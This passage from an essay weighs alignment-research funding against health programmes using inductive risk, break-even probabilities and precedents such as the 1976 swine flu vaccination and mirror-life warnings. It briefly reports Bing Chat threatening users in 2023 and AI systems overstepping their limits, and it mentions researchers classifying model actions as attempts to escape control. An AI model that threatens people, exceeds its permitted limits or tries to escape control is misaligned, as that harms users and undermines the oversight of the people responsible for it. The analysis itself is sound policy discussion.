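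For most large causes of death, the corrections to the burden estimates would be small. Researchers have decades of data on ischaemic heart disease, so the error in its estimated burden is small compared with the differences between diseases. No plausible prior would change that estimate much, and the optimizer's curse hardly affects the disease's place at the top of the table. The corrections are much larger for estimates of a grant's benefits, because nobody knows how many deaths a new project on heart disease will prevent. A funder who discounts the promised benefits of alignment research has to discount those of heart disease research by the same method.

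## How much evidence is enough when the stakes are high

E3 gives no weight to weak or ambiguous evidence, whatever the stakes. According to I3, refusing to use a number amounts to treating the probability as zero. Both claims depend on how much evidence a funder should require before acting. Philosophers of science have debated a version of this question since the mid-twentieth century.

### The cost of each kind of error

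Nobody can prove a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, traces the term to Carl Hempel.

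Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas reports that the physicist Hans Bethe investigated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and found the chance infinitesimally small. Douglas also gives the everyday examples of emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack, and courts, which let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. GRADE's exception for life-threatening situations follows the same reasoning as the emergency room example.

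*Gatekeeping* (2026), a history of cold fusion, extends the principle to decisions about which ideas scientists take seriously. Research funders make similar decisions. A funder errs if it pays for alignment research to prevent a catastrophe that was never going to happen, or if it refuses and the catastrophe happens. E3 sets a standard of evidence that doesn't depend on how bad each error would be. Supporters of exclusion could still defend a high standard, but they would have to argue that wasted grants are worse than missed dangers, which the poor quality of the evidence doesn't show.

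High stakes can lower the probability a funder needs before it acts, but they don't make a catastrophe more likely. Douglas argues that values can help determine how much evidence to require but can't stand in for evidence. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1% but reports 3%, because missing the danger would be terrible, has already allowed for the stakes. If a funder then lowers the probability it requires for the same reason, it counts the stakes twice.

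### Who should weigh the errors

Many scientists would rather not make such value judgements. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that they don't have to, because their job is to report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Suppose tests make it fairly likely that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet vaccinating pet monkeys but not for a doctor vaccinating children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the batch will get it wrong for one of them, but both can use a probability.

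Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that 90% is the right figure, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admitted that this was a serious difficulty for his view.

Douglas sides with Rudner and cites a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats the pollutant dioxin and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many showed cancer. Calling too many doubtful slides healthy makes dioxin look safer than it is, while calling too many cancerous leads to needless regulation. An industry-sponsored review in the 1990s helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. AI researchers face similar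 choices when they decide which of a model's actions count as an attempt to escape control. A funder can't see those choices in a final percentage, so it should ask how the researchers made them.

The funder's role is easier to settle, because it has to act. Even on Jeffrey's view, the funder's job is to weigh the two errors, as his doctor or vet does. Jeffrey's argument also counts against E3, which rules out a forecast for every purpose at once. A forecast might be good enough to justify keeping watch but too poor to enter in a burden table beside asthma, just as a vaccine might be acceptable for monkeys but not for children.

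### The break-even probability

A funder can work out what probability would justify a grant before asking how likely the catastrophe is. Take the earlier choice between a health programme that saves 100 lives and alignment research that removes one hundred-thousandth of the probability, *p*, of 800 million deaths. The research saves more lives in expectation if

*p* × 800,000,000 × 0.00001 > 100,

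which simplifies to *p* × 8,000 > 100, or *p* > 1.25%.

This break-even probability is low because one wrong choice loses far more lives than the other. If the catastrophe was never going to happen, choosing the research means saving 100 fewer lives. If it was otherwise certain, choosing the health programme means saving 8,000 − 100 = 7,900 fewer lives in expectation. A funder who chooses the research at the break-even probability therefore accepts a 79 in 80 chance that there was nothing to prevent.

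The funder now only has to decide whether the risk is above 1.25%. LEAP's medians for 2100, 2% under slow AI progress and 10% under rapid progress, are both above it, so a funder who trusts them can choose the research without deciding between them. LEAP's forecasts for 2050 fall on either side of the threshold, at 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress, so a funder using those does have to decide. A funder who can't choose between 0.01% and 3%, as in the original example, still has to weigh the two.

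For that funder, the 1.25% threshold applies to the weighted average of the two estimates. If the funder sees a 55% chance that the true figure is 0.01% and a 45% chance that it is 3%, the figure is more likely than not below the threshold. But the average is about 1.36%, so the research still saves more lives in expectation.

The break-even probability also depends on what share of the risk the research removes, which is at least as hard to estimate as the risk itself. Only that share changes in the table.

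| Share of the risk removed | Lives saved if the catastrophe were otherwise certain | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 0.125% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 | 1.25% |
| 1 in 1 million | 800 | 12.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 80 | None, because the health programme always saves more |

If the research is ten times less effective than the funder thought, LEAP's 10% forecast no longer justifies the grant. Two funders who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the grant, and they can use the calculation to see where their estimates differ.

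### Smallpox vaccination before an attack

Health researchers have used break-even probabilities for a threat whose likelihood nobody could estimate well. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government considered vaccinating people against smallpox in case terrorists released the virus, but the vaccine occasionally kills. In *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, Bozzette, Boer and colleagues (2003) modelled several kinds of attack. They calculated how likely each would have to be for vaccination to prevent more deaths than it caused, without trying to estimate how likely an attack actually was.

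Vaccinating health workers across the country in advance would kill an estimated 25 people. If the authorities instead waited for an attack, then isolated patients and vaccinated only their contacts, an estimated 300 people would die in an attack on a building and about 55,000 in the worst attack on an airport. Vaccinating health workers in advance would save lives on balance if the probability of the building attack was above 22%, or if that of the worst airport attack was above 0.2%. At those probabilities, vaccination would have to save about 114 lives in the building attack (25 divided by 22%) or 12,500 in the airport attack (25 divided by 0.2%) to offset the 25 deaths it causes.

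Vaccinating the public as well as health workers would kill an estimated 482 people, so an attack would have to be much more likely to justify it. Bozzette and colleagues concluded that the government should vaccinate health workers unless any attack was very unlikely, but vaccinate the public only if a national attack or several attacks were likely. Officials with access to secret intelligence could compare their own estimates with these thresholds without publishing the estimates.

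The thresholds did not end the argument. In Relias Media's *RAND study*, Bozzette says that most critics accepted the model but disputed the conclusions. Health professionals tended to find the president's vaccination plan too aggressive, and defence analysts not aggressive enough. Still, it is easier to debate whether an attack is likelier than 1 in 500 than whether to take smallpox seriously.

The method needs more guesswork for AI. Bozzette and colleagues based their smallpox model on European and North American outbreaks since the Second World War, and they had data on how well the vaccine works and how often it kills. They mainly lacked the probability of an attack. A funder considering alignment research lacks the probability of the catastrophe, a record of similar events and a measured effect of the research, so its threshold is much rougher than their 0.2%.

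### What a refusal implies

I3 is right about a burden table, where leaving out AI catastrophe has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. But someone can leave out the number without believing it is zero. Jeffrey made this point about statisticians who thought nobody could justify a numerical probability for some hypotheses. They didn't mean that people should be certain those hypotheses were false.

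A funder can also act on the danger without ranking it. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* (2026), a forum post, rejects most arguments for AI risk as lacking evidence but supports preparing for hypothetical AI threats as part of general preparedness. Its Finnish author cites a national policy of keeping critical services running through unexpected crises, which now covers digital threats too. A health agency could similarly leave AI catastrophe to a specialised body such as the UK AI Security Institute. This answers I3 only if that body does the work, because the danger gets no attention if every agency assumes another is responsible.

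Turning down a particular grant doesn't mean the funder thinks the probability of catastrophe is zero either. In the example, a funder that wants to save the most lives and accepts the other figures should choose the health programme if it puts the probability below 1.25%. Refusing the research grant shows only that the funder puts the risk below that level or expects less from the research.

Suppose the same research becomes cheaper, so that it displaces a health programme that would save only 10 lives. The break-even probability falls to 0.125%, or to 0.0125% if the programme would save only one life. A funder who still refuses is acting as if the risk were even lower. E3 requires refusal however cheap the grant is and however many people might die, which amounts to treating the risk as zero. I3 is therefore a good objection to E3 as a general rule, but a poor one to a funder who has assessed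 a particular proposal and decided that the money would do more good elsewhere.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Policymakers face the same problem when they decide whether to regulate AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects on society arrives slowly. Governments that act early may commit to measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They describe the evidence as strong for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but say the evidence for risks from future systems consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

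Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a good record can be misleading when a disaster has no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

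Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The October 2026 paper *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the quality of the evidence instead of estimating probabilities, and similarly treats weak evidence as a reason for policies that seek more.

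Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by asking for more research, and Casper and colleagues warn that AI companies could do the same. This history shows that people can abuse such requests, but not that the requests are always wrong, because these are cases where the danger turned out to be real. People have also acted on weak evidence of harm and later had to reverse course, as with the warning labels on saccharin.

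Casper and colleagues were partly answering a 2024 proposal by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, including Narayanan, that would require a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. They found its milestones too vague and complained that five of the 17 had not disclosed their ties to industry. In 2025 a slightly larger group led by Bommasani set out a fuller position. They want policy to rest on credible evidence that policymakers can act on, with a focus on the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology. They also want governments to speed up the search for evidence by encouraging tests before release, protecting independent researchers and monitoring harm afterwards. By then the two sides agreed on much of what governments should do next.

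Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments especially need to justify policies that impose heavy burdens on some people and much lighter ones on others. They set a lower standard for measures with lower stakes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they advocate "reducing uncertainty as a first-rate policy goal". In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they again oppose drastic restrictions and favour making society more resilient.

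Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor belonged to the writing group for the international report, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. They can work from much the same evidence and still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. None of their arguments implies that a funder should ignore AI risk until the evidence is strong, and several support paying for research now.

### Whether research needs less proof than restriction

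Research grants are usually much cheaper than restrictions on AI, so it seems obvious that they need less evidence. Cost alone doesn't show this, because the break-even probability depends on the cost relative to the benefit. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost a million lives by delaying medical advances but remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe were otherwise certain, the restriction would save 80 million lives, so it breaks even at 1,000,000 ÷ 80,000,000 = 1.25%. This is the same threshold as for the research grant, even though the restriction costs 10,000 times as many lives. (The numbers are invented, but so are the ones for the grant.)

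There are better reasons to hold grants to a lower standard than restrictions. A grant doesn't forbid anyone to build or use AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about freedom has much less force against it. A funder can also stop after a year or two, whereas companies can't recover several years lost to a mistaken restriction. And the effect of a restriction may be harder to predict, since Narayanan and Kapoor think it would probably increase the danger.

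Research can also produce the missing evidence. Its value depends on whether that evidence could change a later decision. In the earlier example, a funder who thought 0.01% and 3% equally likely could save about 50 more lives on average by learning which was right before choosing a grant. A study with a 10% chance of finding out is worth about 0.1 × 50 = 5 lives, so a funder with only one grant to make should not give up a health programme that would save 100 lives to pay for it. If the answer would guide 20 later grants of the same size, the study would be worth about 100 lives, the same as the health programme. Early research is therefore most valuable when large decisions depend on it, including government decisions about whether to restrict AI.

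This argument favors alignment research that measures whether AI systems acquire unintended goals, or that tests whether safety methods keep working as models become more capable. It gives less support to projects that might reduce the danger without improving anyone's understanding of it. Grants also can't buy everything Casper and colleagues want. If a company keeps its incident records secret, a university team may need a disclosure law more than money.

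A funder could begin with cheap studies and pay for expensive ones only if the results justify it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends a similar approach for testing AI models. Evaluators start with less demanding methods and move to longer, more realistic tests when early results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. According to the paper, nobody yet has a good way to measure how much information a test provides. A funder would have the same difficulty with studies.

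### The people who lose research money

Patients can die if a funder moves money away from the study of their disease, though the comparison with restrictions can make research seem to have almost no downside. Nobody will know which patients a different grant would have saved, but the break-even calculation already includes them as the 100 lives on the other side of the inequality. A funder who leaves them out will think that almost any probability of catastrophe justifies the research.

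If the promise of new evidence lowers the standard for funding a study of AI, it must do the same for a study of a neglected disease, since medical research produces evidence too. A patient with a rare disease could fairly ask why uncertainty about AI deserves priority over uncertainty about a treatment.

In the comments under *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, its author makes this case more strongly, arguing that the real alternative to acting on AI without evidence is to spend the money on another problem where there is evidence of a benefit. Another commenter replies that good evidence about one option is not good evidence that it is the better of the two. A donor might discount the estimate for AI heavily because of its poor quality and still find it higher than the estimate for global health. Both points are sound. There may be excellent evidence that a health programme saves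 100 lives, but it doesn't show whether research on AI risk would save 80 or 120.

*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, accepts that acting on preliminary evidence can be right when missing a real danger would be far worse than a false alarm. But it warns that when researchers present weak results as strong ones, limited resources for safety may go to the wrong problems while real vulnerabilities go unexamined. A funder can therefore treat even a low probability of catastrophe as a reason to support the research and still require good methods.

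The loss to patients also depends on how much money the funder moves. A small AI programme might replace only the weakest health proposals, which would have saved few lives. As the programme grows, it displaces better health proposals, and the extra AI projects are probably less promising than those the funder chose first. Both changes raise the break-even probability. Suppose the first AI grant displaces a health programme that would save 10 lives, and a later AI grant is half as effective as the first and displaces a health programme that would save 100. The break-even probability rises from 0.125% to 2.5%, so a funder who thinks the risk is 2% should make the first grant and refuse the later one.

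## Unprecedented harms that health and science funders have acted on

Governments and charities have several times spent money, or refused to spend it, because of warnings about harms that had not happened yet. They have rarely ignored the weakest of these warnings, as E3 requires, or weighed each one by its probability, as I2 requires.

### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began falling ill with influenza, and one died after an overnight hike. Most had the usual strain, but laboratories found a different virus in the dead man and a few others. It resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. That virus had since seemed to infect pigs almost exclusively. Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed the episode from interviews and official files in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). By March, the evidence of human spread was one death,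 13 sick men and blood tests suggesting that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. Investigators found no similar spread anywhere else in the world.

Experts still had reasons to worry. Large changes in flu's surface proteins had come just before the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and people under 50 had no specific antibodies to this strain. When the government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most of them put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They did not share these estimates at the meeting because they saw them as personal judgement rather than science. They agreed only that the danger was real and that manufacturers should make enough vaccine for everyone.

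The warning became more alarming as it moved up the government. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked an official for the probability, the official answered "Unknown". Mathews took this to mean above zero, which he thought was enough reason to act, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a 2% or 5% chance had seemed too low to act on. The same day, he wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

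According to I3, refusing to use a number treats the probability as zero. In 1976 the lack of a number had the opposite effect, and officials acted as if a pandemic were almost certain. Mathews also ignored I2, because his reasoning would have justified the same programme whether the probability of a pandemic was 0.1% or 50%.

An explicit estimate would have required separate probabilities that the virus would spread and that it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some advisers may have had the same figure in mind for both. If each probability was 2%, the chance of a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918 was 0.04%, and if each was 20%, it was 4%. Assuming a million deaths in that worst case, the expected toll was between 400 and 40,000 deaths.

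Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December. The pandemic never came, though doctors found one more case with no direct link to pigs, in Missouri. They also began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that causes spreading paralysis, in vaccinated people. Early data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome about 11 times more likely, with roughly one case per 105,000 people vaccinated and one death per 2 million. CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* gives a similar figure from a 2003 review, about one extra case per 100,000. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* reports 450 cases among 45 million people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and Sencer lost the CDC job within months.

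The absence of a pandemic does not show that the decision was bad, because something with a 2% to 20% chance usually doesn't happen. Still, people remember the programme as a fiasco, and supporters of exclusion could cite it as a warning. One death per 2 million people implies about 20 deaths from the vaccine. Even at the lowest estimate of 400 expected deaths, preventing 5% of the deaths from a repeat of 1918 would have offset these. That comparison leaves out the planned cost of $134 million and the work on other diseases that CDC staff expected to interrupt. The advisers also did not know about the 20 deaths when they met.

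A better criticism is that Sencer combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. Manufacturers had about two weeks to order the eggs in which they grew the vaccine, but nobody had to decide in March whether to vaccinate 200 million people. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but the committee never answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travel could spread the virus faster than that.

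In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer could have made mass vaccination depend on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. It is hard to know whether this would have been fast enough. Sceptical state officials said they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak. The actual programme took 11 weeks to reach about a fifth of the population, although it might have gone faster if people had seen the disease.

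Neustadt and Fineberg also recommend asking experts for probabilities, because two people who give different numbers then have to explain why. They expected doctors to resist, since Sencer and the assistant secretary for health were proud of having refused to give any. Their second choice was to ask Alexander's question about what evidence would change the plan. A funder could apply this to AI by deciding in advance which findings would lead it to expand or stop an alignment programme. People who can't agree on the probability of catastrophe might still agree on those findings.

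### The forecast of 10 million deaths from drug resistance

In 2014, the British government asked the economist Jim O'Neill to review the problem of drug-resistant infections. His review estimated that they were already killing about 700,000 people a year and described a scenario in which the toll would reach 10 million a year by 2050. The 10 million figure spread widely. The World Economic Forum's *If leaders don't act now, drug-resistant infections could kill 10m people* (2016) used it to call for political action, and Axios repeated it in the headline of *Drug resistance could kill 10M people per year by 2050, experts say* (2019).

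A scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions held, and it need not include their probability. Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute, which is unconnected with the economist Jim O'Neill, pointed out that the usual warnings would lead readers to think the world was on course for 10 million deaths, and asked how likely that was. De Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, argued that such unreliable global estimates could undermine the campaign against resistance. They wanted more detailed figures that health officials could act on.

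Better figures came in 2022, when an international project called Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance estimated that resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. These deaths would not have happened if the same infections had responded to drugs. In 2024, the project forecast in The Lancet that resistance would directly cause 1.91 million deaths in 2050 and more than 39 million over 25 years.

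O'Neill's review therefore seems to have put the current toll too low and its growth too high. Deaths would have to grow by almost 8% a year to rise from 700,000 to 10 million in 35 years, but only by about 1.3% a year to rise from 1.27 million in 2019 to 1.91 million in 2050. The newer forecast for 2050 is about a fifth of the older one. This gap doesn't prove the review's scenario wrong, because the scenario described a world that had failed to act, and 2050 is still more than 20 years away.

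Funders now support a lot of work on antibiotic resistance. *The threat of mirror bacteria* (Rex, 2025), a newsletter mainly for antibiotic developers, lists more than half a dozen funding sources, including a European fund that started with €100 million for several kinds of health threat and another that pays for late-stage trials of new antibiotics. O'Neill's projection helped get leaders' attention, but nobody can say how much of this money would have come without it.

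Resistance stayed a priority after the forecast shrank because the observed deaths alone justified making it one. A forecast of AI catastrophe has no observed deaths to support it. If a funder cut its probability estimate from 2% to a fifth of that, 0.4%, the estimate would be below the 1.25% at which alignment research broke even in the earlier example.

The 2024 study also estimated that better health care and access to antibiotics could save 92 million lives by 2050. That is more than twice the number of deaths it forecast resistance would directly cause, presumably because better care would also save people with ordinary infections. An estimate of how many lives an intervention could save is more useful to a funder than an estimate of the size of the threat, and nobody has a comparable one for alignment research.

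### Research on potential pandemic pathogens

Gain-of-function research can make a microbe more dangerous, for example by helping it to spread, so that scientists can learn how a natural strain might change in the same way. Laboratory workers have accidentally infected themselves many times, and natural pandemics have killed millions. Critics fear a combination of the two, in which an altered microbe escapes and starts a pandemic.

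Experts did estimate probabilities in this case, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than a million. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work on influenza in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had done some of the experiments, replied that a pandemic should occur less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differed mainly because Fouchier gave much more credit to the precautions in laboratories like his own. The formula of Ord and colleagues is a reason to distrust his lower estimate, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is surely much greater than one in 33 billion.

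The US government paused funding for some of this research in October 2014 while it worked out a policy. NIH paid Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. In a summary, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, project leader Casagrande (2016) explains that the team quantified the risk of accidents but only partly quantified the risk of theft or misuse. The team compared altered microbes with natural ones and did not estimate how dangerous either was in absolute terms.

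NIH had also wanted an estimate of the absolute risk of an accident, but too much data was missing, according to Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*. A funder most needs to know the absolute risk, which a relative figure leaves out. If an altered virus is ten times as risky as a natural one, the risk might have gone from one in a billion to one in 100 million, or from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Ritterson and Casagrande say that the lack of an absolute estimate left people arguing over what level of risk was acceptable and distracted them from the policy.

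The team lacked basic data. Human error was the largest source of risk, but they found only one set of measurements of it from biological laboratories, so they had to borrow error rates from the aerospace and nuclear industries. The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents, or even of how many high-security laboratories it had. Airlines, by contrast, have reported near misses to a national system since the 1970s. They began after 92 people died in the same kind of crash that another crew had narrowly avoided a few weeks earlier. Ritterson and Casagrande thought $5 million a year, about 0.1% of the budget of NIH's infectious disease institute, would fill much of the gap in laboratory data.

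Critics used the numbers that were available. Klotz (2015) had less than a month to respond to a thousand pages, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* examines only the chapter on accidents, largely using Gryphon's own figures. Although the estimate was partial, outsiders could check and dispute it.

The government then issued guidance in 2017 and a stricter policy in 2024, which was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order calling for its replacement within 120 days and an end to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House missed the deadline. A geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for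 the delay.

The replacement finally came out in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. An independent body must review projects that might meet this definition. Agencies have until January 2027 to write their detailed rules, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until the new system is working. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) described the policy as the first explicit ban of its kind. One expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) said that existing safeguards worked and asked what gap another committee would fill.

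Under the policy, research has the potential for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They don't need to be confident, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. This matters for the dispute over AI because the definition is a subjective probability expressed in words, and NIH now has to use it when deciding what to fund. The agency therefore can't consistently claim that expert judgement about a future disaster has no place in its decisions.

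Leaving out the number has a drawback, as it did in 1976. One reviewer might consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic trivial while another considers it intolerable, and the wording would hide their disagreement. It will also be hard to tell whether the policy works, because if no laboratory starts a pandemic, people on both sides can say they expected this.

### Disease X and mirror life

In 2018, an expert panel at WHO added "Disease X" to its short list of diseases that urgently needed research. The name stood for a serious epidemic caused by a microbe not yet known to make people ill. The panel ranked it alongside known threats such as Ebola by judgement, without a burden figure. COVID-19, which was in no burden table at the time, appeared less than two years later. The panel did have evidence that new diseases emerge, since HIV, SARS and MERS had all done so within a few decades.

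Mirror life has no such record. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. For example, 19 of the 20 standard amino acids in human proteins have a handedness, and all 19 have the same one. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but Think Global Health reports that it could become possible in the coming decades.

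Public funders were initially enthusiastic about mirror bacteria. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a 2019 workshop at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting, high-risk projects for the US National Science Foundation. They chose mirror bacteria, hoping they might make drugs that the immune system would not attack. The foundation and public funders in China and Germany paid for early work. John Glass, who attended the workshop, recalls that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there.

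The property that made mirror molecules attractive as drugs later raised fears about mirror bacteria. Immune cells detect many microbes with receptors that fit molecules of a particular handedness, so they might not detect a mirror microbe. Viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. Kevin Esvelt's research on mirror bacteria, which the charity Open Philanthropy began funding in 2019, led other scientists to investigate the danger and ask specialists to look for flaws in the argument. The immunologist Timothy Hand was unconcerned at first, because the body can make antibodies against any shape, but then realised that the immune response could fail before producing any.

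In December 2024, a group of scientists published a warning in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. They wrote that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Common Dreams reports that they also asked funders not to support such work. Several of the scientists had worked towards making mirror cells, including Glass and Kate Adamala, who had shared the first US grant. Their warning is more credible because they had something to lose by giving it, but it could still be wrong.

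Their case rests on a mechanism rather than a probability, and critics dispute the mechanism. Some point out that certain sugars already occur in both mirror-image forms on ordinary microbes, and that the immune system recognises both. An immunologist quoted by AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, thought the warning did not adequately cover immune responses and existing drugs. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly and probably not survive well. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks that a mirror organism is far beyond present-day science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature.

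Researchers can safely test parts of the argument by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. But the only direct test of the whole argument would be to make a mirror organism, which the warning is meant to prevent. Predictions of AI catastrophe are hard to test for the same reason, since a direct test could cause the catastrophe.

Funders responded without waiting for such tests. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and it supported discussions of the danger through its *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* grant. Several other US funders took a similar position, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, while the UK's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse. The US government went furthest, with a July 2026 policy that lists the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous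 gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it.

UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for international limits well before anyone can create a mirror organism. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that an American and a Chinese arms control organisation have jointly said that nobody should ever create one.

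Despite the agreement that nobody should make a mirror cell, scientists still disagree about which earlier steps are acceptable. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, the structures that would let a cell make mirror proteins, because going from them to a living cell might be fairly easy. Zhu wants to develop them because they could make useful drugs more efficiently. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes using an existing agreement among funders of biology to restrict money for the riskiest work. Funders therefore have to judge how much closer each project would bring scientists to making a mirror cell.

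The funding behind the mirror-life warning has also drawn attention, including at a panel covered in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which sponsored a workshop on the subject at the National Academies. Coefficient Giving is also a major funder of AI safety research. The warning is therefore not fully independent evidence that institutions come to take such dangers seriously on their own, although the US government and UNESCO had no obligation to agree with a charity.

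### How closely the cases match AI catastrophe

In most of these cases, a related harm had already occurred. Influenza had caused three pandemics in the 60 years before 1976, resistant infections were killing hundreds of thousands of people a year, and there had been many laboratory accidents and new diseases. The funders were extrapolating from past harms, though sometimes badly, as with the figure of 10 million deaths. A supporter of exclusion could therefore accept all of these decisions and still reject forecasts of AI catastrophe.

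Mirror life is the closest match to AI catastrophe, because the harm has no precedent and the organism doesn't exist. The evidence about AI is better in that researchers can study existing AI systems and have seen some of them overstep their limits. But it is worse in that the argument about AI relies on how future systems and the people around them will behave, while the mirror-life argument relies on fairly well-understood chemistry.

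The two cases differ most in what funders had to give up. Think Global Health's contributors knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of making mirror life, so funders gave up very little by refusing to pay for it. Refusing also removes all of the risk from the rejected project, whereas an alignment grant removes only a small part of a risk that other people are creating.

Suppose a project to make mirror bacteria would lead to drugs that save 100 lives, but would kill 800 million people if the danger is real. (Both numbers are invented.) The funder should refuse if the probability that the danger is real is above 100 ÷ 800,000,000, or one in 8 million. The alignment grant in the earlier example involved the same numbers of lives but removed only one hundred-thousandth of the risk, so its break-even probability was 100,000 times higher, at 1.25%.

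A vague warning can therefore justify refusing to make mirror bacteria but still be far too weak to justify an alignment grant. Refusing would prevent much less harm if another laboratory would make the bacteria anyway. But funders didn't need to agree on a probability of harm, because almost any they found plausible would have led to the same decision. It is harder to decide without an agreed probability when the money would otherwise go to patients.

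The equivalent decision for AI would be to stop funding research that makes AI systems more dangerous. A health or science agency could do that, but the effect would probably be small because private companies pay for most of the work on the most advanced systems. The grants for discussions and technical reports on mirror life are a closer precedent for alignment research. They show that funders will pay to investigate a danger before anyone has observed it, at least when the sums are modest.

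### The limits of precedent

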